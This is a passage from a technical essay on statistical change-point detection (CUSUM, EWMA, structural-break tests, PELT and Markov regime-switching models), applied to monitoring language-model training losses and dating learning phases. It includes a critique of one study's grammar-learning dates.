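No reading in the table or among the three remaining values comes near the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. The highest reading in the table, 60.7, comes before the change. The CUSUM rises to 2.13 at that reading, then falls back. From reading 8 onwards, every value adds between 0.6 and 1.5 to the sum, which passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth after the shift.

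The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, because the sum should have last touched zero just before it. In this example, the sum last touched zero at reading 1, which dates the change six readings too early, although the sum was almost back to zero at reading 7. An engineer who uses an early date to choose a checkpoint discards some useful training but still returns to a point before the change.

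### EWMA, and the charts compared

In 1959, S. W. Roberts proposed another way to use past readings, the exponentially weighted moving average or EWMA:

$$z_n=\lambda y_n+(1-\lambda)z_{n-1},\qquad z_0=0.$$

The newest reading has weight λ, and older readings count for less and less. The alarm sounds when *z* moves further from zero than

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2n}\right]},$$

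which is *L* times the standard deviation of *z*. With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the limit at reading 10 is 0.97. The average in the table has reached 1.02 by then, so the EWMA raises its alarm two readings before the CUSUM. ZClip's running mean is also an EWMA, but ZClip uses it as the baseline for judging single readings, so it doesn't gain this sensitivity to small shifts.

Average run lengths can show which chart is better, which a single sequence can't. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* tabulates them for charts that detect shifts in either direction. The top row gives the mean time to a false alarm, and the other rows give the mean delay before an alarm when the shift is present from the first reading.

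| Shift (σ) | Shewhart | CUSUM | CUSUM, head start | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 40.4 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The CUSUM and the slower EWMA perform almost identically at these settings, so the EWMA's lead in the example was luck. Both detect a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, and then by less than one reading. The EWMA with λ = 0.4 is a good compromise because it has the same false-alarm rate as the Shewhart chart, detects a one-sigma shift in less than a third of the time, and detects large jumps almost as fast.

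The head start is used when restarting a process after a repair that may not have worked. The sum begins at *h*/2 instead of zero, so a remaining fault triggers the alarm sooner. For a one-sigma shift, this cuts the delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4, with few extra false alarms. It would suit a training run that has just resumed from a checkpoint. The K2 Team's largest run, for example, often spiked again soon after resuming.

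The same charts can monitor the noise itself. The textbook chapter describes a method due to the statistician Douglas Hawkins, which feeds the CUSUM with

$$v=\frac{\sqrt{|y|}-0.822}{0.349}.$$

This quantity, *v*, is close to a standard Gaussian when nothing has changed, even if the readings have heavy tails, and its average increases when their spread does. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 6, a CUSUM chart of *v* has an average run length of 251 readings when nothing has changed and takes about 19 readings to detect a 50% increase in the standard deviation. A Shewhart chart of *v* with the same false-alarm rate takes 103 readings to detect the same increase. The CUSUM of *v* may be the more useful chart for gradient norms, which can become erratic without changing their average much.

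### The shortest possible delay

All of these average run lengths are far too short for a training run. For a run of about a million steps, an average run length of one million is more reasonable, since it means about one false alarm per run, but it also means a longer delay in detecting a real shift.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the first general answer. His measure of delay is deliberately pessimistic: it takes the average delay for the worst possible time of change, after the worst possible earlier readings. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the sum is at zero. Lorden proved that when the required average run length is large, no method can have a worst-case delay much below

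$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D},$$

and that the CUSUM achieves this. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ℓ after the change, or the evidence that one new reading adds.

*Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky's (2024) survey of Lorden's work, explains why a CUSUM does this well. If evidence of a change is added up from one fixed moment and no change ever occurs, the chance that the total ever reaches ln γ is at most 1/γ. A CUSUM in effect starts a new total at every step and raises an alarm when any total reaches ln γ. Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least γ. After a real change, the total grows by *D* per step on average, so it takes about ln γ/*D* steps to reach the threshold.

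Lorden's result applies only in the limit of very rare false alarms. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed that restriction. It showed that for any average run length, a CUSUM with its threshold set to give exactly that run length has the shortest worst-case delay of any method.

For a Gaussian mean that shifts by δ standard deviations, *D* = δ²/2, so the delay is 2 ln(ARL)/δ², which matches the earlier rough estimate. With an average run length of one million, ln(ARL) is 13.8, and the formula gives a delay of about 28 steps for a one-sigma shift and about 2,760 steps for a 0.1-sigma shift.

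These figures are somewhat too high, because the formula keeps only the leading term. The statistician David Siegmund found a finer approximation for a one-sided Gaussian CUSUM:

$$\text{ARL}\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^{2}},\qquad b=h+1.166,$$

where Δ is the actual shift minus *k*. It gives 10.3 for the one-sigma entry in the table, where the exact value is 10.4. For an average run length of one million, it gives a delay of about 24 steps for a one-sigma shift, with *h* near 12, and about 1,500 for a tenth of a sigma, with *h* near 84. So the leading term is nearly right for the larger shift but almost twice too long for the smaller one. A one-sided Shewhart chart with the same average run length needs a limit of 4.75 standard deviations and takes about 11,000 steps to detect the one-sigma shift.

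Delays for a single run vary a lot around these averages. Xie and colleagues illustrate the CUSUM with a shift of a tenth of a sigma after 500 readings, which is invisible in a plot of the data. At a threshold of 2 on *W*, their chart detects the shift 60 readings later. That was lucky, since Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 250 readings at that threshold and a false alarm about every 1,000 readings. At a threshold of 1, the same data trigger a false alarm at reading 112.

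The CUSUM is only this fast if *k* matches the shift. A chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 12 takes about 113,000 steps to detect a shift of a tenth of a sigma, because an average rise smaller than *k* still lets the sum drift downward. An engineer who doesn't know what size of shift to expect can run several CUSUMs at once, with slightly higher thresholds to offset the extra false alarms. A generalised version checks for every possible size of shift. Lorden proved that its delay approaches the bound for each size. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note, however, that it takes more computation than later adaptive versions, which estimate the size as readings arrive.

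### When tests come every 1,000 steps

A chart of test scores works in the same way, but each reading is a test. Suppose the team tests a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. One false alarm per million steps now means an average run length of only 1,000 tests, so the threshold can be much lower. Even so, a drop of one standard deviation in the score takes about 10 tests to detect, or more than 10,000 steps. A drop of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 240 tests, which is more than a fifth of a run of 1.1 million steps. (The leading term alone would give almost 1,400 tests, so it is badly misleading here.)

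Only large changes show up quickly. At this false-alarm rate, a one-sided Shewhart chart has a limit of 3.1 standard deviations, so a drop of four standard deviations has about an 80% chance of triggering the alarm at the next test. That test comes, on average, 500 steps after the drop. Phase I is also slow, because a baseline of 100 tests takes 100,000 steps of training, and the scores should be improving during that time.

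The best record to monitor therefore depends on how strongly the change affects each one. A CUSUM on the loss detects a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in about 1,500 steps. A test run every 1,000 steps takes roughly as long to detect a shift of three standard deviations in its score. A new skill that hardly changes the average loss but greatly improves one test score will show up sooner in the test, even though the test is run less often.

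### What the guarantees require

Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, states the classical assumptions that the readings are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. The average run length depends on the readings before the change, so a wrong guess about the distribution after it only makes the chart slower to detect the change.

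The distribution before the change has to be estimated, and small errors matter more when false alarms must be rare. With a baseline of 100 independent readings, the estimated mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. If it is too low by that much, the average run length of the one-sigma CUSUM falls from one million to about 113,000, because a baseline error affects the chart in the same way as a lasting shift. With 10,000 readings, the typical error is a hundredth of a standard deviation, and an estimate too low by that much reduces the average run length to about 800,000. But few stretches of a loss curve are flat enough to give 10,000 usable readings.

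An error in the standard deviation has a similar effect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that the usual factory estimate is more than 10% too low about a tenth of the time, which makes the limits too narrow, and it recommends widening them. In one example with 100 baseline readings, raising the EWMA's *L* from 2.938 to 3.384 gives 90% confidence that the average run length is at least 465, and the chart takes only slightly longer to detect a one-sigma shift. The wider limits still assume Gaussian readings, and the K2 losses were not Gaussian. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume one known distribution before the change and another after it, and develops a detector that needs only bounds on the readings and their mean.

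Readings are not independent when neighbouring ones tend to be high or low together, as happens when the mix of training data drifts. Their sum then varies more than a sum of independent readings would, so false alarms are more frequent than the calculated average run length implies.

A loss spike violates the remaining assumption, that there is a single lasting shift. The flagship K2 run's one-step spike of about 15 standard deviations would add 14.5 to a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5, enough to pass the threshold of 12 on its own. A simple fix is to cap each standardised reading, for example at 4, before adding it. A one-step spike then adds at most 3.5, while the same run's 151-step spike would still trigger the alarm within four steps. The capped CUSUM is no longer exactly optimal, but the cap prevents most false alarms from isolated spikes and delays detection of large, lasting shifts by only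 a few steps.

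## How do economists date breaks in a finished record?

An economist dating a break in growth or inflation usually has the whole record, unlike someone using a control chart, who has to judge each reading before later ones arrive. The economist has readings on both sides of every candidate date and doesn't need to fix a baseline in advance. Economists' tests apply to many kinds of regression, but a record whose mean may jump is enough to show how they work.

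### From a known date to an unknown one

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date chosen beforehand. An engineer could apply it at step 210,000 of the flagship K2 run, where the team switched the training data. Suppose a record has *n* readings with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the candidate date falls after reading *t*. The average of the first *t* readings has variance σ²/*t*, and the average of the rest has variance σ²/(*n* − *t*). Squaring the difference between the two averages and dividing by its variance gives

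$$W(t)=\frac{t(n-t)}{n}\cdot\frac{(\bar y_{\text{after}}-\bar y_{\text{before}})^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With Gaussian noise and no break, *W* exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. (Chow's original version estimates σ² from the data, which matters little in a long record.)

That limit is valid only if nobody looked at the data before choosing the date. Richard Quandt suggested, also in 1960, computing the statistic at every date and taking the largest value. The largest of many values is larger than a typical one, so it needs a higher limit. Donald Andrews developed the general theory for this approach in 1993, as Casini and Perron (2018) recount in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. The table gives limits for a change in one parameter, from the corrected version that Andrews (2003) published under the original title, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

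| Dates searched | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 50% of the record | 7.87 | 11.28 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 13.17 |

The 3.79 comes from simulation; the exact figure is 3.84. Someone who searches the middle 70% of a record but keeps the limit of 3.84 will find a break in pure noise roughly a third of the time. The limit doesn't need a larger correction because neighbouring dates split the record almost identically and so give nearly the same statistic.

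That overlap shrinks near the ends of the record. Moving the date from reading 5 to reading 10 doubles the data in the first segment, while moving it from 500 to 505 adds only 1%. Dates near the ends therefore add many nearly independent chances of a false break, and the limit grows without bound as the search extends towards the ends. Short segments also give poor estimates. Researchers usually exclude, or trim, 15% of the record at each end, which Stata's *estat sbsingle* manual gives as Andrews's recommendation for researchers with no better information. In a training run of 1.1 million steps, this rules out any date in the first 165,000 steps, when much of the interesting learning happens.

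The tabulated limits can also be wrong for real data. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model of US economic growth with seven coefficients, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% limit of 26.72, giving a *p*-value of 0.008. Hansen then generated artificial records with no break, using the real predictors and noise matched to the size observed at each date, and ran the same search on them. This form of bootstrap gave a *p*-value of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant. A break in the variance of growth remained clearly significant under the same check. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend always taking the limits from a bootstrap. This advice seems even more apt for training records, since the noise in a loss curve rarely stays the same size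 throughout.

### Several breaks at once

Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks. For *m* breaks at dates *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, with *t*₀ = 0 and *t*ₘ₊₁ = *n*, their estimates are the dates that minimise the total squared error around the segment means:

$$S(t_1,\dots,t_m)=\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\;\sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}(y_i-\bar y_j)^2 .$$

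In a regression, each segment's fitted line replaces its mean.

Trying every combination of breaks quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 2.5 billion ways to place five breaks in a record of 200 readings. But all those combinations use the same 20,100 possible segments, so a program can compute each segment's squared error once and find the best combination by dynamic programming. It first finds the best single break in the first *s* readings, for every *s*, and stores the resulting errors. To place two breaks in the first *s* readings, it tries each position for the last break, adds the error of the final segment to the stored one-break error for everything before it, and keeps the position with the smallest total. Repeating this step places three breaks, then four, and so on. The answer is exact, and the work grows with the square of the record's length, whatever the number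 of breaks.

The method needs a minimum segment length, usually 15% of the record, which allows at most five breaks. This minimum does the same job as trimming and also keeps breaks apart from each other. In a record of 100 checkpoints, two changes ten checkpoints apart cannot both appear in the result. The 151-step spike in the flagship K2 run would be too short to form its own segment.

Economists also have to decide how many breaks there are, which is hard. Boldea and Hall describe the common procedure. The first test compares no breaks with any number from one to five. If it finds evidence of a break, economists keep the best single break, search the segments on both sides for another, and compare the best improvement with a threshold that allows for the search. They continue until a test finds no further break or the count reaches five. Running each test at the 1% level keeps the overall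 error rate to about 5%.

The initial test against several breaks matters because a level that rises and later returns is hard to detect with a single-break test. Casini and Perron warn that a sequence of tests that starts with a single break often stops too early.

### How precise is the date?

For a jump of size κ in the mean, a confidence interval due to Jushan Bai runs from

$$\hat t-c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\quad\text{to}\quad\hat t+c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa^2},$$

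where *c* is 7.7 for 90% confidence and 11.0 for 95%. The record's length does not appear. Only readings near the break help to date it, so a longer record narrows the date as a fraction of the whole but not in steps. A one-sigma jump has a 95% interval of 11 readings either way, and a jump of a tenth of a sigma has one of 1,100. If the readings are test scores taken every 1,000 steps, even the one-sigma jump is uncertain by 11,000 steps in each direction.

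Correlated noise widens the interval further. If each reading's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous reading's, and the correlation decays geometrically as readings get further apart, averages vary as though σ² were three times as large, so the interval becomes three times as wide.

Bai's intervals also tend to be too narrow when breaks are small. An alternative by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller covers the true date more reliably but can be very wide. For the break in the variance of US growth, Hansen reports a 90% interval from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983 by Bai's method, and from late 1980 to late 1993 by theirs. For the doubtful break in the forecasting model, the Elliott-Müller interval runs from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011, which excludes the best single date, the last quarter of 1980. When two respectable methods give such different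 intervals, the date is probably not worth quoting to the nearest quarter.

### Charging for each break

Statisticians outside economics more often let a penalty decide the number of breaks. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write the general objective as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } j)+\beta m,$$

where *C* measures how badly one set of parameters fits a segment and β is the price of each change point. Without the price, the best fit would put every reading in its own segment.

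For jumps in the mean, *C* can be the squared error divided by σ². Splitting a segment at *t* then lowers the total of *C* by exactly *W*(*t*), the Chow statistic, so β is in effect the limit that *W* must exceed. Each extra break adds two parameters, a level and a date. The Akaike criterion sets the penalty at 2 per parameter, or 4 per break, which is far below Andrews's limits and would produce many false breaks. The Bayesian criterion sets it at ln *n* per parameter, or about 9.2 per break for 100 readings and 27.8 for 1.1 million. Both penalties assume independent noise. With the correlated noise described above, β would have to be about three times as large to have the same effect.

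Binary segmentation is the simplest way to search. It finds the best single break, keeps it if the misfit falls by more than the penalty β, and repeats on each side. This is fast but can miss breaks that improve the fit much more together than singly. In a record of 300 readings whose middle 100 are higher by κ, the best single break lowers the misfit by 16.7κ²/σ², while both breaks together lower it by 66.7κ²/σ². With β = 11.4, the Bayesian penalty for this record, an exact search will typically find both breaks once κ exceeds about 0.59σ, whereas binary segmentation typically finds neither until κ reaches about 0.83σ.

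The exact search again uses dynamic programming. Let *F*(*s*) be the lowest penalised cost for the first *s* readings, with *F*(0) = −β. Then

$$F(s)=\min_{t<s}\,\bigl[F(t)+C(y_{t+1},\dots,y_s)+\beta\bigr].$$

Killick and colleagues' method, PELT (pruned exact linear time), speeds this up by discarding values of *t* that can never again be the best last change point. If *F*(*t*) plus the cost of the segment from *t* + 1 to *s* is at least *F*(*s*), a break at *s* will be at least as good as one at *t*, whatever comes later. For costs like squared error, discarding *t* does not change the answer.

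The "linear time" in PELT's name depends on new change points continuing to appear as the record grows. Killick and colleagues point out that this may not happen when a fixed period is sampled more often. A loss logged at every training step is an example. If no break improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it, PELT discards almost no candidate dates. For a log of 1.1 million losses with no accepted break, it would have to evaluate about 600 billion segments. Averaging the losses in blocks of 100 reduces this to about 60 million, but then breaks can be dated only to the nearest block.

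Penalised methods don't need a minimum segment of 15%. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018), in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*, prove that the spacing needed between changes depends on their size. Up to a constant factor, no method can reliably locate changes closer together than (σ²/κ²) ln *n* readings, where σ is the noise level and κ is the size of the jump. In a log of 1.1 million losses, that is about 14 steps for one-sigma jumps and 1,400 for jumps of a tenth of a sigma. They also prove that penalised least squares comes close to the best possible accuracy, as does a version of binary segmentation that searches many random stretches of the record.

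These results apply to means that stay constant between jumps. If the record has a trend, the same methods will approximate the slope with a series of steps, producing false breaks.

### Repeating the test on new data

*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) shows that these tests fail as monitors if they are rerun with a fixed 5% limit whenever a reading arrives. Each run has a small chance of reporting a false break, and with enough repetitions a test is certain to report one.

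Their solution is a limit that rises as monitoring continues. The monitor needs *m* initial readings with no break in them, a requirement that *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) refers to as noncontamination. It estimates the mean from those readings, then adds up the differences between each new reading and that mean. A later version of the boundary, set out in *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013), raises an alarm after *j* new readings if the sum, in units of σ, is further from zero than

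$$c\,\sqrt{m}\,\Bigl(1+\frac{j}{m}\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac{j}{j+m}\Bigr)^{\gamma},\qquad 0\le\gamma<\tfrac12 .$$

Larger values of γ make the monitor more sensitive at the start. The constant *c* sets the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. This is a much stronger guarantee than an average run length, because a control chart always raises a false alarm eventually.

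The drawback is that later shifts take longer to detect. With 1,000 initial readings, γ = 0 and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, *c* is about 2.24. A one-sigma shift at the start of monitoring then takes about 76 readings to detect, but one that begins 100,000 readings later takes about 7,700. A CUSUM chart with an average run length of one million takes about 24 readings in either case, if its baseline is accurate.

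Page's restart at zero shortens the delay in detecting late changes. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) found that comparing only a moving window of recent readings with the baseline also worked better for late changes. For a long training run, the CUSUM chart with an explicit average run length looks like the better choice, because one false alarm per run is tolerable but a delay of thousands of steps may not be.

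### Dating grammar in a language model

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied offline methods to the learning of grammar. They trained a small model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of grammatical contrast. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. At each checkpoint they recorded the gap between the log perplexities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and they looked for when that gap changed. The checkpoints were closer together early in training, at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800.

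They dated each category in two ways. The first used an offline statistic that they call CUSUM, though it differs from Page's chart. It subtracts the average gap before each candidate date from the average after it, and picks the date with the largest absolute difference. The second used ruptures, a Python library of change-point methods, with a cost function that responds to changes in the whole distribution of the gap as well as its mean.

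| Category | CUSUM date (step) | ruptures date (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Complex noun-phrase islands | 28,000 | 9,750 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, first set | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| *Wh*-islands | 350 | 9,750 |
| Scope of sentential negation | 7,650 | 8,200 |

The last row is unusual because the two dates were more than 2,000 steps apart in 22 of the 23 categories where the model still preferred the ungrammatical sentences at the end of training. Manna and colleagues preferred the CUSUM dates because those dates separated the categories more clearly. The average CUSUM date was step 20,367 for the nine categories that the model learned late and step 7,351 for those it got right from early on. The corresponding ruptures averages were 6,994 and 6,234.

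Some of the disagreement comes from the CUSUM formula, which lacks the weighting in the Chow statistic. With *n* checkpoints and independent noise, the difference between the two averages has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1t+\frac1{n-t}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{t(n-t)}} .$$

With 100 checkpoints, this standard deviation is 0.20σ at point 50 and 0.46σ at point 5, about 2.3 times as large, so the largest difference is more likely to fall near an edge by chance. The standard CUSUM statistic, which Wang and colleagues show is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test, multiplies the difference by √(*t*(*n* − *t*)/*n*). This gives the noise the same standard deviation at every date. The square of the statistic, divided by σ², is *W*(*t*).

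The weighting matters a lot when the jump is modest. Suppose the mean jumps by one sigma at point 50 of 100. The unweighted difference at point 5 will exceed the one at point 50 about 15% of the time, and the same is true of point 95. With the standard weighting, the chance for each is about 0.1%. For jumps of several sigma, both versions nearly always date the break close to where it happened.

The published dates cluster near the edges. In 15 of the 23 categories that the model got wrong, the CUSUM date is step 350 or 1,250, the second or third checkpoint that Manna and colleagues list. The dates at steps 28,000 and 30,000 are close to the other end.

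A smooth trend can have the same effect as noise. If the gap changes by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, the unweighted difference is the same at every date, and noise alone determines which is largest. Even without noise, the largest difference comes at the first permitted date if the gap changes quickly and then levels off, and at the last if the change accelerates. Trends probably explain why the late-learned categories have later dates on average, since noise alone would push dates towards both ends in every group. The standard weighting would not fix this, because it would only move the false date for a steady trend to the middle of the record.

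Uneven spacing is a separate problem, because both methods, as described, ignore the number of steps between checkpoints. Since the gaps widen, a quantity that changes steadily per step appears to accelerate from one checkpoint to the next, which makes a late CUSUM date more likely. The middle checkpoint also falls early in the run, so a method that favours the middle of the list will tend to give early dates.

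That may partly explain the ruptures results, which take only five values across the 67 categories: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. By default, the library considers only every fifth point as a possible break, which would produce such a grid if the researchers left the setting unchanged. They also used the first break ruptures detected, while CUSUM picks the single largest difference, so the two methods could give different dates even on a clean record with two real changes.

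Manna and colleagues interpret the dates as evidence of a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. This has some separate support, because the sizes of the attention weights began to differ between layers at about steps 4,000 to 6,000. But the learning rate was set to rise for 32,000 steps, longer than the whole record, and had reached only about a fifth of its peak by step 6,000. One would expect the weights to change at an accelerating rate under that schedule, even without a critical phase.

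The same checkpoints could give more convincing dates. Plotting each gap against the training step would show whether it jumps, bends or drifts. The weighted statistic with a bootstrap limit would then show whether a jump stands out from the noise. For a bend, fitting straight-line segments against the step number, as Aoyama and colleagues did for induction heads, would suit the curve better than fitting a change in the mean.

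## How do regime-switching models infer a hidden state?

Break-dating methods treat every segment of a record as new, so the first three recessions in a growth series don't help them recognise a fourth. A regime-switching model can use the earlier ones because it assumes that the same few hidden states recur. These models usually also assume that the probability of each state in the next period depends only on the current state (Song and Woźniak, 2020, *Markov Switching*). A sequence of states that follows this rule is a Markov chain, and outside economics the full model is usually called a hidden Markov model.

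### Hamilton's model of recessions

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied the idea to US output after the Second World War. In its simplest form, growth in quarter *t* is

$$y_t=m_{s_t}+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where the state *s*ₜ is 1 in an expansion and 2 in a recession, each state has its own mean growth *m*, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. From state *i*, the economy moves to state *j* in the next quarter with probability *p*ᵢⱼ. (In the 1989 version, growth also depends on how far each of the previous four quarters was from the mean of its own state.) Hamilton did not tell the model when recessions had happened. The fitted model still picked out recurring shifts from positive to negative growth, and its estimates imply that a typical recession lowers output permanently by about 3%.

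Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, compares two sets of values for the simple form, one from the official recession dates and the other from the growth figures alone.

| | From official dates | From growth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth in expansions (% a year) | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| Mean growth in recessions (% a year) | −1.2 | −0.48 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 3.5 | 3.34 |
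| Chance that an expansion continues | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Chance that a recession continues | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The chance of staying in a state determines how long visits to it last. If that chance is *p*, a visit lasts exactly *d* periods with probability *p*^(*d*−1)(1 − *p*), and the average is

$$\text{expected duration}=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The values in the last column give an expansion lasting 12.5 quarters and a recession lasting 3.8. Statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models* replicates the 1989 version and gives about 10.4 and 4.1.

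A constant *p* assumes that a state's age has no effect on its chance of ending, and this assumption may be wrong even for recessions. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (1997) found that expansions were more likely to end when young and contractions when old.

### The filter by hand

A filter estimates the current state from the readings so far by predicting and then updating. Suppose a standardised training log has an ordinary state with mean 0 and a disturbed state with mean 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both. The chance of entering the disturbed state is 0.01 per reading and the chance of staying in it is 0.95, so disturbances last 20 readings on average.

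Let *q* be the probability of the disturbed state after the previous reading. The prediction for the next one is

$$q^-=0.95\,q+0.01\,(1-q).$$

When the reading *y* arrives, Bayes's rule combines this prediction with the density of *y* in the ordinary state, *f*₁, and in the disturbed state, *f*₂:

$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{q^- f_2(y)}{q^- f_2(y)+(1-q^-)f_1(y)} .$$

A reading of 2 is about 7.39 (e²) times as likely in the disturbed state as in the ordinary one. If *q* starts at 0, the first prediction is 0.01. A reading of 2 raises it to 0.0739/(0.0739 + 0.99), or about 0.07. Two more readings of 2 give the rest of the table.

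| Reading | Value | Predicted | Updated | Smoothed, after reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A fourth reading of 0 would bring the probability back down to 0.31.

The filter uses the same evidence as Page's CUSUM chart. Each reading of 2 adds 2 to the log odds, just as it would to the CUSUM's running total. The prediction step serves the same purpose as the CUSUM's restart at zero, because it keeps the predicted probability from falling below 0.01 however long the training log has been uneventful.

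The filter also needs an estimate of how often disturbances begin, which affects how quickly it detects them. If the chance of entering the disturbed state were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the filter would need six readings of 2, rather than three, to raise the probability of that state above one half.

Smoothing revises the earlier probabilities once later readings are available. It works backwards from the last reading:

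$$\Pr(s_t=i\mid\text{all})=\Pr(s_t=i\mid\text{up to }t)\sum_j p_{ij}\,\frac{\Pr(s_{t+1}=j\mid\text{all})}{\Pr(s_{t+1}=j\mid\text{up to }t)} .$$

In the example, the filter gave the disturbed state a probability of only 0.07 at the first reading. That probability rises to 0.70 when the later readings are included, because a disturbance at readings 2 and 3 probably began at reading 1 or just after it.

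### Estimating the model

In practice, the analyst must estimate the means, the noise and the transition probabilities from the same record. Before each reading arrives, the filter gives a density for it by averaging the states' densities, weighted by the states' predicted probabilities. The log-likelihood of the record is the sum of the logarithms of these densities at the observed readings, and the estimates are the values that maximize it.

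The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm is a common way to estimate the model's parameters. It starts from a guess at their values and computes the smoothed probability that each reading belongs to each state. It then re-estimates each state's mean as the average of all the readings, weighted by these probabilities. It re-estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as the expected number of such moves divided by the expected time in state *i*. Repeating these steps never lowers the likelihood, but they can end at a local maximum, where small changes make the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere.

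The states that fit best may not be the ones the researcher had in mind. In *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model*, Boldin refitted Hamilton's 1989 specification to revised output data and got similar estimates only with the original sample period, 1952 to 1984, and one particular set of starting values. Two other local maxima had higher likelihoods, and neither divided the record into recessions and expansions. With a longer sample, the maximum near Hamilton's estimates disappeared.

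Hamilton recommends starting the algorithm from many different points and keeping the model small. The postwar US record contains only 11 recessions, or about 50 quarters, and only those quarters show how the economy behaves in a recession.

### States that recur and states that don't

A network that has learned division rarely unlearns it, so a model in which every state can return is an odd description of learning. Siddhartha Chib proposed a one-way version in 1998. From each state the process can only stay or move on to the next, and it never leaves the last. With three states, the transition probabilities are

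$$P=\begin{pmatrix}p_1&1-p_1&0\\0&p_2&1-p_2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where row *i* gives the chances of moving from state *i* to each state. This is a change-point model written as a Markov chain, so the same filter and smoother apply. Because each state occurs only once, a single run gives one duration from which to estimate each *p*, and it gives no information about what the next state will look like.

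Hamilton's original model and Chib's both keep the transition probabilities fixed. *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* describes models in which they vary with other data, such as leading economic indicators, an approach that Andrew Filardo applied to business cycles in 1994. For a training run, the chance of entering the disturbed state could depend on a quantity *x* such as the recent gradient norm:

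$$\Pr(\text{enter})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}} .$$

According to the K2 Team's figures, the first phase of its largest run had a spike about every 2,500 steps, and the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the log gradient norm. These figures give *a* ≈ −7.8 and *b* ≈ 0.64. A log norm three standard deviations above average would then add 1.9 to the log odds, about as much as one reading of 2 in the worked example, so the extra variable would speed up detection by about one reading. Economists can use only a few such variables because they have so few recessions to study, but the accepted part of that K2 run alone contained 154 spike episodes.

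Two separate chains look better for a network that keeps what it has learned but has repeated bouts of instability, since neither a one-way chain nor a recurring chain fits it alone. A one-way chain would track the stage of learning, and a two-state chain would switch between calm and unstable, with the gradient norm influencing the switch. Economists have faced a similar problem. Hamilton points out that the variance of US growth fell permanently in 1984 while recessions kept recurring. Treating those two kinds of change as independent reduces the number of transition probabilities from 12 to 4. With five stages of learning and two levels of stability, it would reduce the number from 90 to 6.

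Independence is only an approximation for training runs, since spikes in the K2-V2 run came mostly early. Rolling back to an old checkpoint returns the network to an earlier state, so the one-way part of the model should follow only the accepted trajectory.

### Maps of small training runs

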